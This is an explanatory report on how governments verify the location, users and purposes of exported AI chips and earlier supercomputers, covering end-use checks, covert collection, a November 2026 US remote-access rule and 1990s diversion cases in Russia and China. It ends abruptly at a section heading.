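# Verifying how exported AI chips are used abroad: inspection by consent and covert intelligence

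## What has to be verified, and the two ways of finding out

Verifying exported AI chips means finding out, after they leave the exporting country, where they are, who uses them and for what purpose. These chips are processors that train and run large AI models. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), such as the H100 from the American company Nvidia. Operators install hundreds or tens of thousands of them in data centres, which supply the servers with power, cooling and network connections. The United States has restricted their export since October 2022 because, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), China uses such chips to speed up military planning and improve calculations for nuclear, hypersonic and other weapons.

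The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is the part of the US Commerce Department that administers controls on dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Its main instrument is the export licence, which a seller must obtain before sending a controlled item to a particular country, buyer or use. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 applies beyond the first sale. According to the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, Commerce may require a licence for an export, for a reexport from one foreign country to another and for a transfer within a foreign country. Commerce alone investigates violations and enforces the controls.

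Licences can carry conditions. For example, a January 2026 rule in the Federal Register on chip sales to China requires the receiving company to screen its own customers so that no barred party can use the chips remotely. Officials cannot tell from the licence file whether a company abroad is complying with such a condition. They use the term "diversion" when goods go to a place, user or use that BIS did not authorize.

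### Five questions

Whether a buyer has kept to the terms is a bundle of separate questions, and evidence that settles one of them may have no bearing on the next:

1. Are the delivered chips at the site?
2. Have they stayed there?
3. Are they running?
4. Who uses them, on the spot or over a network?
5. For what work?

Presence is the simplest to establish. An inspector counts the servers and compares their serial numbers with those on the seller's invoice. This shows only what was there on the day of the visit. A server with eight H100s weighs about 130 kilograms and sells for a few hundred thousand dollars, so a few lorries can remove a small site's stock overnight. To learn whether the chips have stayed, a government needs a second visit, seals, or a signal that the equipment keeps sending after the inspector leaves.

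It matters whether the chips are running, because idle chips may be held for resale elsewhere. A building without enough electricity to run the chips cannot be their real destination. BIS's 2025 guidance lists as a warning sign any data centre that cannot confirm it has the power, cooling and floor space for the servers on order. Power lines and waste heat are hard to hide at a large site, so an outside observer is more likely to learn that chips are running than to learn anything about the customers.

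A data centre's customers may be in another country and may never visit it. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes remote access as using the computing power of chips in another company's data centre, typically by renting capacity, without receiving any hardware, software or technology. A rack that serves a bank in Kuala Lumpur looks the same as one that serves a software company in Shanghai, so an inspector has to read contracts, invoices and access logs to tell them apart. The inspector then has to check the customers' ownership records, since a tenant with a Singapore address may have a parent company in Beijing.

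It is even harder to establish what work the chips do. The same GPU can train a language model at night and rank shopping suggestions during the day. The evidence of what it did consists of job logs, program code and engineers' testimony. The data-centre operator may have none of these, because tenants usually keep their software and data confidential, even from the operator.

For some years, Chinese companies that could not lawfully buy the best American chips rented time on them abroad, so knowing where a chip was did not establish who was using it. Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that remote access supplies 24% of China's AI computing power, with Southeast Asia, and Malaysia above all, as the main hub. Nobody outside the companies can audit that figure. But an inspector who only counted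 chips could have found every one of them in its proper rack, switched on, with the right serial number, and missed the remote use entirely.

### Inspection by consent

A government that wants to inspect chips abroad itself is limited by its jurisdiction. International lawyers distinguish the power to make law from the power to enforce it. A state may write rules for conduct abroad, within bounds that other states sometimes dispute, and the United States does so when it claims that its export rules follow an American chip wherever it goes. But in the *Lotus* case of 1927, the Permanent Court of International Justice held that a state may not exercise its power in any form on another state's territory unless a rule of treaty or custom permits it. Searching a building and seizing a server are both exercises of power, so a warrant from an American judge gives an American official no legal right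 to enter a Malaysian data centre.

American officials can inspect a data centre abroad with consent, which normally has to come from both the host state and the operator. The host state allows foreign officials to work on its soil, through a standing arrangement or case by case, and may insist that its own officials accompany them. The operator gives them access to the site and its records. Operators have a reason to agree, because BIS can refuse them the next licence. It can also put a company on its Unverified List, for parties that it could not verify through a check, or on the Entity List, whose members need a licence for controlled goods. A buyer may have accepted visits in advance as a condition of its licence, but this gives American officials no right to enter against the will of the host government. If that government refuses, the only remedies are actions the US government can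 take at home.

BIS calls its visits end-use checks. It carries out a pre-license check before deciding on an application. The official tries to establish that the buyer exists, does the kind of business it describes and has premises that suit the goods. Since the chips have not yet left the seller, the official cannot answer any of the five questions at this stage, but can discover that a "data centre" is really a flat or a mailbox. A post-shipment verification takes place after delivery. The official asks to see the goods, compares them with the shipping papers and asks the staff what they do with them. In both cases the company generally knows that the visitor is coming, which gives it time to find its records but could also give a dishonest company time to hide misuse.

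Export control officers carry out many of these checks. They are BIS officials posted to embassies and consulates, and each covers a region, often of many countries. BIS also sends US-based agents on short trips, and embassy staff from other services fill gaps. Mint reports that the United States is sending more export-control staff to its embassies and that US officials are beginning to vet the owners of Nvidia chips in Malaysia.

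The terms of consent limit what an official can learn from a visit. An operator that lets an official count servers has not necessarily agreed to show its customer contracts, and the host state's privacy or commercial secrecy laws may forbid it to do so. The usual visit therefore works well for confirming that the chips are there but poorly for identifying who uses them, unless someone negotiated access to the records beforehand.

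Suppliers and private auditors can also visit data centres. In 2025 BIS advised suppliers to obtain a written statement from each data centre that it has the infrastructure to run the servers and that the end user may operate there. It described confirming these statements through site visits by the supplier or independent certified auditors as good practice. Private visits are much easier to arrange than official ones because a supplier's engineer exercises no state power and generally needs only a visa and the operator's invitation. But the supplier earns its money from the customer it is inspecting, and an auditor may depend on either of them for its fee.

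### Covert collection

The alternative is to find out without asking. No treaty or settled rule of custom bans peacetime espionage between states as such. States spy on one another and protest when they catch someone, but the practice continues. Some lawyers apply the reasoning of *Lotus* and conclude that an agent who works secretly on foreign soil violates that state's sovereignty. Others answer that a practice so old and so general cannot be unlawful in itself. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), an unofficial restatement of international law for cyberspace, takes the middle position that peacetime cyber espionage is not unlawful as such, but the method may be. Some treaties do restrict specific people. The Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations of 1961 lets embassies gather information about the host country only by lawful means and obliges diplomats to respect local law.

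Domestic law is much stricter. Nearly every state punishes espionage, and many also punish unauthorized access to computers and the theft of trade secrets, whoever ordered it. Suppose an American intelligence officer pays an administrator at a data centre in Johor, in southern Malaysia, for its customer list. Even if American law authorizes the operation, both may still be committing crimes in Malaysia. If the officer has diplomatic immunity, the Malaysian government can only expel them, but the administrator has no immunity and may go to prison.

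The main covert means are these:

- Human sources: employees, brokers or officials who report in secret, and who may know what a customer intends.
- Intercepted communications: calls and messages among sellers, buyers and users, often the most direct evidence of who is behind a purchase.
- Cyber access: entry into the networks of an operator or a customer, where account records and job logs are.
- Hidden devices: trackers or sensors in a shipment or a building, which report where goods are.
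- Overhead imagery: pictures from satellites or aircraft of buildings, power supply and cooling plant, including pictures in infrared.

Secret methods do not all carry the same legal risk. A satellite in orbit is outside every state's territory, and governments have long tolerated photography from orbit, whereas an aircraft needs permission to enter foreign airspace. An agency that plants a tracker in a crate on American soil acts under American law, and any legal difficulty begins when the crate crosses a foreign border. Bribery and hacking abroad are the clearest breaches of local law, but they are also among the few secret ways to obtain customer records.

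Secret information is also awkward to act on. A government that cites an intercepted message to refuse a licence or prosecute a smuggler may reveal that it can read the channel, and so lose access to it. Citing an inspector's report does not carry this risk, because the operator already knows about the visit.

### The rule of November 2026

For most of the period since 2022, American chip controls depended on where the hardware was going and on the nationality of the company receiving it. A change in October 2023 barred exports to third countries when the chips were "for an entity" with headquarters in China or Macau. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (National Law Review, 2026) explains that this wording did not expressly cover the sale of computing time, and data centres multiplied in the countries around China to sell it. WilmerHale quotes earlier BIS advice that a provider of computing capacity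 ships nothing to the user, so its service falls outside the export regulations.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) changed this. It is an interim final rule, so it took effect at once while the agency still collects comments. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives 19 November 2026 as the date of publication and effect, and 19 January 2027 as the deadline for comments. BIS drafted the rule with others, and its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing and directing it. ("Super intelligence" is the current American administration's official term for AI.) EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026)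 reports that the rule appeared while members of Congress were pressing Commerce over its handling of Megaspeed, a chip-diversion case in Singapore. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), dated 1 December, still describes the terms as BIS published them.

The central provision is a new section, 744.24, of the Export Administration Regulations. It requires a licence to export, reexport or transfer advanced chips, or servers containing them, if the party knows that they will go to a data centre outside the United States that provides, or will provide, more than 12,000,000 "aggregate TPP" of computing power to or for certain companies. These are companies headquartered, or with an ultimate parent headquartered, in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the American list of states under arms embargo. The list comprises China (here including Hong Kong), Russia, Iran and 19 others. BIS decides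 on applications case by case.

TPP stands for total processing performance, the measure of chip power in American export rules. It is twice the peak number of multiply-accumulate operations per second, in trillions, times the length in bits of the numbers in the operation. The factor of two is there because a multiply-accumulate counts as two operations, a multiplication and an addition. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, which gives

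1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,832 TPP.

Aggregate TPP is the sum over all the chips in a group. Dividing 12,000,000 by 15,832 gives 757.96, so 757 H100s stay just under the threshold and 758 exceed it. BIS did not publish a conversion into hardware. The National Law Review worked one out from approximate figures for each product:

| Hardware | Approximate TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed 12,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
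| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Nvidia GB200 rack with 72 GPUs | 2,592,000 | 5 racks |
| Nvidia GB300 rack with 72 GPUs | 3,888,000 | 4 racks |

The new threshold of 758 H100s is low. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a worldwide licensing scheme that the Biden administration issued and BIS never enforced, would have let each customer receive 26,900,000 TPP a year without a licence, or about 1,700 H100s. In its 2025 guidance, BIS told exporters to look harder at data centres above ten megawatts. But 758 H100s fit into 95 servers, which draw about one megawatt before cooling, at roughly ten kilowatts per server. With the newest hardware, the same computing power fits into four racks in a corner of a hall, which is too small to find by satellite.

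The threshold measures the computing power that the covered companies can access, not the size of the building. A data centre with 10,000 H100s that rents 700 of them to Chinese companies provides about 11.1 million TPP and stays below the threshold. If it rents out 800 to them, it provides about 12.7 million and exceeds it. The two cases look identical on the data centre floor, so an inspector could tell them apart only from the customer accounts.

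Splitting the capacity among several addresses does not help the operator, because the count covers all "linked data centers". Holland & Knight describe these as separate sites whose network connections, physical or digital, let them operate as a single pool. Four hundred chips in Malaysia and four hundred in Indonesia can therefore count as one facility under the law. To know whether they do, an inspector at either site would have to understand the operator's network, including the part in the other country.

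BIS has also announced that it reads the older "for an entity" control as already covering rentals in which a Chinese company or another company of concern was the exclusive or primary remote user, with more than half of a data centre's computing power. If a site with 1,000 H100s rents 600 to one Chinese company, the rental is about 9.5 million TPP, which is under the new threshold but still in breach on this reading. BIS maintains that the control always meant this and invites companies in violation to report themselves. Morrison Foerster call the Bureau's assertions about past deployments contestable, which is understandable given the earlier advice on computing services.

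The words "to or for" mean that a verifier has to find out whom the user is working for or supplying, as well as who the user is. According to the preamble, as Holland & Knight quote it, the control can apply when the tenant is a company from an unrestricted country that trains models for a Chinese firm or supplies models to one.

BIS leaves most of this verification to the companies. Under these regulations, "knowledge" of a forbidden use includes awareness of a high probability of it. To show that it had no such knowledge, a seller must obtain information on how the data centre screens its customers, keep the records and be able to produce them. The screening must cover direct and indirect ownership or control by persons in the restricted countries. If the data centre cannot or will not supply enough information, its failure "presumptively provides you with 'knowledge'", according to the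 rule as quoted in the National Law Review, and the seller may proceed only after resolving the doubt.

In effect this is inspection by consent, done on paper. No American official crosses a border, but a data centre that keeps its customers secret has trouble buying more chips. This works better against data centres that withhold information than against those that lie. A data centre that hands over a false list of customers has met the formal request, and the seller has little means, and perhaps little wish, to discover the falsehood.

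The obligation also continues after delivery. If an operator that served only local banks later starts selling computing power above the threshold to a Chinese company, BIS treats the change of use as a transfer inside the country, and the operator needs a licence even if it had no part in importing the chips. Sellers must warn buyers of this when they ship without a licence. Data centres that already provided a "significant volume" of computing power to covered companies before publication have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) notes that the rule does not define "significant volume" and suggests 12 million TPP as a reasonable guess.

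A separate part of the rule still applies by country. Advanced chips now need a licence to enter, or change hands within, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whatever the use, because BIS sees an unacceptable risk of diversion there. When it reviews applications, BIS will consider how effective the country's own export controls are and how well the country coordinates with it on enforcement, according to a summary in the National Law Review (2026). This gives the five governments a reason to allow end-use checks. BIS has also warned that countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or a lower standing in the American control system. The United Arab Emirates has a licence requirement of its own, with an exception for transactions among preapproved entities.

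Recipients with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt from the five-country requirement if the supplier reports to BIS every month. The reports list the parties and their parents, the final destination, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. An inspector could later count the chips and compare the result with these reports. The exemption does not cover the control on remote access, where WilmerHale find no exception for data centres that American companies run abroad. The new section does not apply to data centres inside the United States, because chips that stay in the country have not been exported.

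The remote-access control has one substantial exemption, for "commercial recommender systems", which rank or suggest products and content to users of shops and social media. The data centre must provide the access exclusively for such systems, and the supplier must report the arrangement to BIS. The definition excludes anything that generates text, images, audio, video or software. Whether a Chinese tenant needs a licence can therefore depend on what its programs do, even though the same hardware could train a language model equally well. The report to BIS records what the parties declare about the work. Confirming that declaration would require access to the tenant's computing jobs, which neither the rule's customer screening nor an ordinary end-use check provides.

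The rule also formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, along with a 2024 authorization that let BIS approve data centres in advance.

Some of this may not survive a court challenge. The Export Control Reform Act refers to exports, reexports and transfers of items, and a company that sells computing time to a customer abroad does not hand over an item. BIS had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to give it power over such services, but Congress has not passed it. WilmerHale therefore doubt that the statute supports every part of the rule. They also note that the rule does not identify which existing prohibition the 90-day licences would lift, so an operator in Johor with a Chinese tenant is left unsure what it would be violating on 18 February.

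## Supercomputers sold under supervision, 1986 to 2000

The United States tried to control who used its exported computers long before the November 2026 rule. In the 1980s officials worried about supercomputers, the fastest machines of their day, which cost ten million dollars or more. The best known came from Cray Research, an American company. The same Cray model could be used to forecast storms at a weather service or simulate a nuclear explosion at a weapons laboratory.

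The United States and Japan had coordinated their controls on supercomputers since 1984, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (1998). Officials were already considering who used the machines as well as who owned them. The State Department's *Domestic Safeguards for Supercomputers* (1985) records a secret meeting at which an under secretary described an existing international regime that barred nationals of countries under Western embargo, mainly the Soviet bloc, from access to supercomputers. The meeting concerned machines inside the United States, where a visiting scientist could run a calculation and take the results home without exporting any hardware.

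### The Cray in New Delhi

India wanted at least two supercomputers to forecast the monsoon. In December 1986, after a year of deadlock, American and Indian negotiators reached a tentative agreement on safeguards for the sale of one $15 million machine. The Christian Science Monitor's *Planned sale of US computer to India points up snags in relations* described the deal as the first purchase of such sensitive technology by a non-Western country. Some Americans feared that the technology would reach the Soviet Union, with which India had close ties.

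The United States and India signed the agreement in October 1987. India had asked for the XMP-24, a Cray with two processors, but settled for a less powerful system, according to the Los Angeles Times' *India Gets OK to Buy Advanced U.S. Computer*. Selling a weaker machine was itself a safeguard because it limited what anyone could gain by misusing it.

The Cray went to the national centre for medium-range weather forecasting in New Delhi. According to *Fray over Cray* (Martin and Raghuram, 1996), the United States sold it under strict conditions and kept it under direct American security until 1994. This supervision was continuous, unlike the occasional visits BIS makes today.

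The best evidence that the supervision worked is an Indian complaint. In May 1992 the Times of India reported that scientists had tried to use the weather service's Cray for "urgent calculations" on a combat aircraft and surface-to-surface missiles, and that the centre had turned them away. *Cray Deal a Casualty of Atomic Weapon Fears* (Auerbach, 1993) reported that Cray officials cited the episode in the safeguards' favour. The episode suggests that the rules stopped people who asked openly and gave their real purpose, but it doesn't show whether they would have stopped a forecaster who quietly ran a job for a friend in the missile programme.

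Supervision also cost Cray a sale. India agreed to buy a second Cray supercomputer, for the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore, and the company built it around 1990. The Bush administration then spent two years arguing over how to prevent its use for nuclear weapons and missiles. India withdrew from the deal in December 1992, and the $10 million machine stayed in a Wisconsin factory, where Cray used it to test spare parts.

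Meanwhile India had spent $10 million on developing a supercomputer of its own, the Param, which linked up to 256 small, readily available computers. How good it was is uncertain. Auerbach put the latest model at 28 times the power of the undelivered Cray. Five years later GAO reported that US Energy Department officials believed the Param series could reach about 2,000 MTOPS, but that they had been unable to obtain access to test it. (MTOPS, millions of theoretical operations per second, was the unit of American computer controls at the time. An H100 performs about a million times as many operations as a 2,000-MTOPS machine, though on much shorter numbers.)

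Lisa Kjaer of Cray complained that Washington had created a competitor and that India resented giving up control over the use of its own computer. Gary Milhollin, who directed the Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control, argued instead that if India had to build its own machine, the policy of making a Cray hard to buy had succeeded. But American officials had no say over who used India's Param, as they had to some extent with a Cray.

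### How the safeguards worked

In 1993 the United States approved the sale of an $8 million Cray for weather analysis in China, according to Stanford University's *Current Risks*. This was a harder case because China, citing sovereignty, did not then allow American officials to check computers after delivery. Day-to-day supervision by the vendor and the buyer therefore mattered more than it would have in a country that admitted inspectors.

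The usual instrument was a security safeguard plan. The exporter submitted it, the buyer signed it, and sometimes the importing country's export authorities certified it too, as GAO's *Export Controls* (1999) explains. By the late 1990s American regulations offered up to 36 conditions from which officials could choose. A strict plan worked roughly like this:

1. Before shipment, officials approved the buyer and the intended work. The exporter undertook to protect the machine from diversion on the way, and might have to confirm its delivery and installation.
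2. The buyer kept the computer in a secure room and admitted only people on an access list.
3. The vendor's staff had access to the machine, so that people who did not work for the buyer could see how it was used.
4. Staff inspected the usage logs every day and kept them for at least a year.
5. An independent consultant audited both the computer's use and the safeguards every quarter.
6. Some buyers also had to accept inspections at short notice, including a review of their programs, or electronic monitoring from a distance.

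The Hong Kong Observatory, the city's weather service, accepted particularly strict terms for its Cray. Tech Monitor reported that the computer would sit behind a glass wall under closed-circuit cameras 24 hours a day, and that only a handful of officers with security clearance could use it. Chan Chik-cheung, a senior scientific officer in forecasting, was barred. The restriction left fewer people to monitor, but it also prevented some legitimate use of the computer by the Observatory's own staff.

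### What a monitor could learn from a log

A weather service is about the easiest user to supervise because it runs the same few programs at the same hours every day, after new observations come in, and each run takes about as long as the last. A typical usage log lists who ran each job, when, and how much processor time it took, so a monitor who knew the routine could spot a six-hour job at three in the morning under an unfamiliar name and ask about it.

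A user could get around this by giving a weapons program the name of a forecasting program, borrowing an approved colleague's account, or cutting a long calculation into pieces the length of ordinary jobs. The user could also plausibly describe the calculation as research, because forecasters test new models. If the buyer's administrator controlled the system, he could alter the log, which was one reason to want the vendor's staff on site.

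To find out what a job really computed, a monitor had to examine the program and its data. This was expensive, intrusive and required an expert. Even an expert could struggle to tell weather models from bomb designs, because both involve hydrodynamics, the physics of moving fluids.

Universities were harder to supervise because they have many users and no fixed routine. When Cray planned a machine for Israeli universities, critics cited a study saying that one of the universities supplied physicists to a nuclear laboratory and that scientists at another institute on the network worked on the hydrodynamics needed for bomb design. Cray and US officials replied that the security plan minimized the risk and that Cray's own staff would have access to the computer, according to the Wisconsin Project's *Israel Gets High-Speed Computers*.

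Engineers tried to make the computer do more of the monitoring. By 1994 American developers were working on a version of the Unix operating system that would run only approved programs, and on a sealed recorder, like an aircraft's black box, that could not erase its entries. They were also working on software that would shut the computer down unless the manufacturer updated it on schedule, and on tools that would search long logs for suspicious activity. None had yet proved cheap, sensitive and hard to defeat all at once.

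By 1998 the government had largely stopped checking how exported supercomputers were used. Commerce officials acknowledged that they no longer reviewed computer logs, had made no short-notice visits and did no remote monitoring. They left it to exporters to make sure that buyers kept to the conditions, and exporters were not always reliable. The Bureau of Industry and Security later charged Sun Microsystems, a Californian computer maker, with failing to comply with the conditions of seven licences issued in 1998 and 1999.

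The number of machines under safeguards had also shrunk. In January 1996 the Clinton administration sorted countries into four tiers by risk. The third tier held 50 countries, including China, Russia, India, Pakistan and Israel. Civilian buyers in these countries could now receive machines of up to 7,000 MTOPS without a licence, while buyers who raised military or nuclear concerns still needed a licence for machines of 2,000 MTOPS or more. The seller had to decide which kind of buyer each customer was.

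US officials had voted against sending a computer to a secret Israeli military site because, in the words of a Cray official, it "was going into a black hole". After the change, machines below 7,000 MTOPS no longer needed a security plan, so the sale could go ahead even though no American would be able to see the computer, the Wisconsin Project's *Israel Gets U.S. Supercomputer for Secret Military Site* reported.

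### Machines in Russian weapons laboratories

Within a year, American computers had reached Chelyabinsk-70 and Arzamas-16, the two laboratories that designed Russia's nuclear warheads. Russia had asked for such machines in the summer of 1996, and the administration had returned several licence applications without action, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (1997). A spokesman for Convex, an American maker, told the Wisconsin Project that the company had been ready to adopt a security plan for its machines (*U.S. Says "No" to Supercomputers for Russia's Nuclear Weapon Labs*).

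The laboratories then obtained computers without any supervision. Silicon Graphics, another Californian maker, sent four machines worth $650,000 to Chelyabinsk-70 in September 1996 without a licence, according to the Arms Control Association. Silicon Graphics (1997) said in a press statement that it had understood the machines were for environmental research. The company had reason to doubt this even without an inspection. The Wisconsin Project pointed out in *Russia’s Nuclear Labs Get U.S. Supercomputers* that a 1995 Commerce Department guide for exporters gave the site's product line as "development of nuclear weapons" and listed no civilian line.

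Public accounts say the US government learned of the purchases from a Russian official's remarks, not from an end-use check. In January 1997 Viktor Mikhailov, Russia's minister of atomic energy, said publicly that his ministry had bought American supercomputers for its weapons laboratories. The news shocked the US government, according to Milhollin in the Wisconsin Project's *Testimony*. The accounts differ on when the Commerce Department began investigating. RFE/RL's *Russia* (1997) dates the start to mid-February, after a Russian minister's remarks, but Silicon Graphics said on 18 February that it had been working with the department for a month.

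Russian officials had spoken of one IBM computer, bought through European middlemen, but in October 1997 the New York Times reported that Arzamas-16 had 16 of them, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Expose About Russian Purchase of Advanced U.S. Computers*. A Moscow company had supplied them. According to the Los Angeles Times (1997), IBM said it was trying to locate and recover any machines shipped to Russia and had dropped an overseas reseller that refused to help. An IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty in 1998 and paid $8.5 million. Silicon Graphics pleaded guilty to two felony charges in 2003 and agreed to pay $1 million in criminal fines and $182,000 to settle civil charges, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security.

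### The Sun server in Changsha

In the Chinese case, a Hong Kong reseller sold a Sun E5000 server, rated at about 2,700 MTOPS, in December 1996. The buyer was supposedly a scientific institute near Beijing, and a civilian institute could receive the server without a licence. The server instead went to the Changsha Institute of Science and Technology, a military institution about 800 miles from Beijing, also known as the National University of Defense Technology.

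On 31 March 1997, less than two months after the export, the Bureau of Export Administration (now BIS) received a statement listing the buyer as "China Scientific Inst." and the use as "city electricity". Both were false, according to the bureau's later charging letter.

A Commerce official asked the US embassy in Beijing about the Changsha institute, and an embassy officer asked China's trade ministry. The ministry first denied any military connection. It later said the real buyer was a company with military ties and that the papers given to Sun were fictitious. By June the Americans had located the computer, and Secretary of State Madeleine Albright raised the matter with her Chinese counterpart, as the South China Morning Post's *Research threat as US cracks down on technology exports* reported. The computer returned to the United States in November.

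William Reinsch, the Commerce under secretary in charge of export controls, argued that finding such cases showed that the safeguards worked, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Is China Diverting High Technology to US Foes?*. An opinion piece, the Washington Examiner's *Guess Who’s Misusing a Computer?* (1997), replied that the administration had looked only because congressional committees asked it to. The charging letter shows that an investigation was under way by the end of March, but not who prompted it. On both accounts, officials traced the machine through inquiries and diplomatic contacts. They could not have found it by a routine visit, because China allowed none.

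Sun returned the machine, but the legal penalty was small. In 2003 two of Sun's Hong Kong affiliates agreed to pay $11,000 each and not to trade in export-controlled items with the Changsha institute for a year. The affiliate named in the published settlement neither admitted nor denied the charges.

### A duty to visit every machine

These cases led Congress to write computer checks into the defence authorization act for fiscal 1998, which became law on 18 November 1997. Exporters now had to give notice before sending a computer of between 2,000 and 7,000 MTOPS to a third-tier country. Five agencies had ten days to object, and if any of them did, the exporter needed a licence. Section 1213 also required Commerce to carry out a post-shipment verification of every computer above 2,000 MTOPS exported to those countries from that day on, whether or not the sale had needed a licence.

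The notices gave the agencies buyers' names to check. GAO found that between February 1998 and March 1999 the agencies reviewed 938 proposed exports and let 828 proceed. They demanded licence applications for 101, of which Commerce approved 16, denied 6 and returned 79 without action. Nine of the objections concerned buyers that had already received fast American computers without a licence. But the screening depended on what the agencies knew. A Defense Department study warned that officials presumed a buyer was legitimate if they had no information about it.

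Commerce had embassy staff make the visits or sent teams, typically of two agents, on trips of two or three weeks. Under its checklist, they had to record the computer's serial number, location and any upgrade, and check whether the work matched the stated purpose. They also had to find out whether anyone had remote access to the machine and why. They noted whether security at the site seemed too strict for a commercial business, which could be a sign of military use.

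Commerce's figures for the first year, as GAO published them, were these:

| Country | Computers exported | Visits completed | Visits not completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 191 | 1 | 190 |
| Israel | 82 | 42 | 40 |
| Russia | 33 | 21 | 12 |
| India | 29 | 20 | 9 |
| United Arab Emirates | 20 | 11 | 9 |
| Egypt | 11 | 2 | 9 |
| 13 other countries | 24 | 7 | 17 |
| Total | 390 | 104 | 286 |

Commerce had checked 27% of the machines. Outside China it had checked 103 of 199, or about half. Most of the unchecked machines were in China, which would not allow visits to the 105 computers that had arrived before an arrangement on checks in June 1998. Another 82 fell outside that arrangement because they came without a Chinese end-user certificate. Commerce thought it futile to ask for these visits, so not all 187 were individually refused. Most of the other missing visits were planned or awaiting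 action at an embassy.

Commerce told Congress that all 104 completed visits were favourable, meaning that an official had seen the computer and found nothing inconsistent with the terms of sale. That count excluded the only apparent diversion the visits had found, in which a distributor had apparently sold two computers to a military user in breach of the rules. Commerce classed that check as incomplete because it was still investigating.

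GAO concluded that a visit confirmed where a computer was but could establish only to a limited extent what it did. In May 2000, GAO officials told the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee that visits were important for detecting and deterring physical diversion, but that as traditionally conducted "they do not verify computer end use". The visiting officials had no special training in computers, and experts at the US weapons laboratories considered it easy to hide what a machine was doing.

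Commerce also objected to the burden, arguing that the visits took agents away from investigations and that the duty would soon become impossible to fulfil as computers grew faster and cheaper. GAO answered that Commerce could not name any other check it had failed to make because of the visits, and had no analysis of when the duty would become impossible.

In April 1998 scientists at Los Alamos, an American weapons laboratory, built a machine of almost 38,000 MTOPS in four days from 70 ordinary processors, for $150,000. Officials could keep track of Crays, but they could not realistically visit every machine of the same power assembled from ordinary parts. The administration raised the licensing thresholds in July 1999, though the requirement for visits still began at 2,000 MTOPS. By October 2004 the Bureau of Industry and Security required post-shipment reports on licensed exports to third-tier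 countries only for computers above 190,000 MTOPS.

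## Checks that depend on the host government: China and Russia

China refused almost all American visits to inspect its imported computers until June 1998, and an arrangement made that month did not end the problems. The Commerce Department announced its 100th end-use check in China under Secretary Norman Mineta (July 2000 to January 2001) and called it a good sign of cooperation. But the State Department's *China Cooperating on Verifying Technology Exports, Official Says* (2004) reports that Chinese authorities had frustrated American teams for years before the two governments tried again in 2004.

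In April 2004 a Chinese vice minister of commerce and Kenneth Juster, the US under secretary who headed BIS, exchanged letters that set out procedures for end-use visits. In October Juster told reporters that his teams were making visits on the agreed schedule without "any resistance" and had so far found no diversions.

### A visit under the 2004 understanding

The United States classified the understanding, but auditors, regulations and congressional critics have made much of the procedure public. It works roughly like this:

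1. Before shipment, the Chinese buyer obtains an End-User Statement from China's Ministry of Commerce. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions and Clarification of Export and Reexport Controls* (2007) made this compulsory for goods that need a licence and, in most cases, cost more than $50,000.
2. The US Commerce Department asks the ministry for a visit. The company cannot agree on its own. In October 2007, as GAO reported, the ministry barred Chinese companies from hosting foreign officials for export-control interviews or investigations without its permission.
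3. The visit has to take place within 180 days of shipment. In other countries American officials may carry out checks for up to five years, according to the law firm Kelley Drye, which summarized a congressional report on BIS.
4. At the site, the official carries out an ordinary post-shipment verification, which may cover the records of what became of the goods instead of the goods themselves. Commerce's guidelines tell officials to write down evasive answers.

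Any clauses on who accompanies the American official or how long a visit may last are still secret. Visits elsewhere give some idea of the length. *The U.S. Technology Fueling Russia's War in Ukraine* (2024), a report by the Democratic majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, describes teams of two agents that usually complete 25 to 30 checks in a week abroad. That is five or six each working day, which leaves an hour or two per site, including the drive. An official who read one serial number a minute for an hour could check 60 servers, or 480 GPUs at eight to a server. Visits in China may well be longer, but a large data centre holds tens of thousands of GPUs.

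For AI chips, the 180-day limit matters more than the length of the visit. If a Chinese company receives its servers on 1 January and an American official sees them in May, then from July the company can move them without expecting another visit, although the chips will be useful for several more years.

BIS claims a wider power to check than the understanding gives it in practice. The International Trade Administration's *China Country Commercial Guide* states that BIS may check goods after shipment whether or not they needed a licence. But the understanding requires an End-User Statement, and a buyer of goods that needed no licence normally has no reason to obtain one.

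Between fiscal years 2002 and 2007, Commerce approved 1,466 licences to send chip-making equipment and materials to China, and 903 of them required Commerce to carry out a post-shipment verification. GAO concluded in 2008 that these checks were still limited, even though the understanding with China allowed more than before. GAO could not publish the number of checks because Commerce objected that doing so would show violators what it checked most often and where.

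The Validated End-User program, which Commerce created in June 2007, showed that a company's consent was of little use without the ministry's. The program let selected Chinese companies receive some controlled goods without individual licences. In exchange, the companies agreed to keep records and admit American officials for "on-site reviews", which would go further than an ordinary check. For example, a chip factory might have to show its customer orders so that officials could verify whom it supplied.

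The Chinese government had not agreed to these reviews. It wanted them to follow the 2004 understanding or a new agreement, and asked Commerce not to approve more companies in the meantime. Commerce then asked the first five companies to obtain End-User Statements that its own regulation did not require, so that it could request visits under the old procedure. The two governments postponed the one review that Commerce had requested. The American export control officer in Beijing told GAO that she knew of no procedures for conducting such a review. GAO recommended suspending the program until there was an agreement. Commerce disagreed, arguing that the 2004 understanding covered all export-control inspections in China.

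### Pressure through the companies

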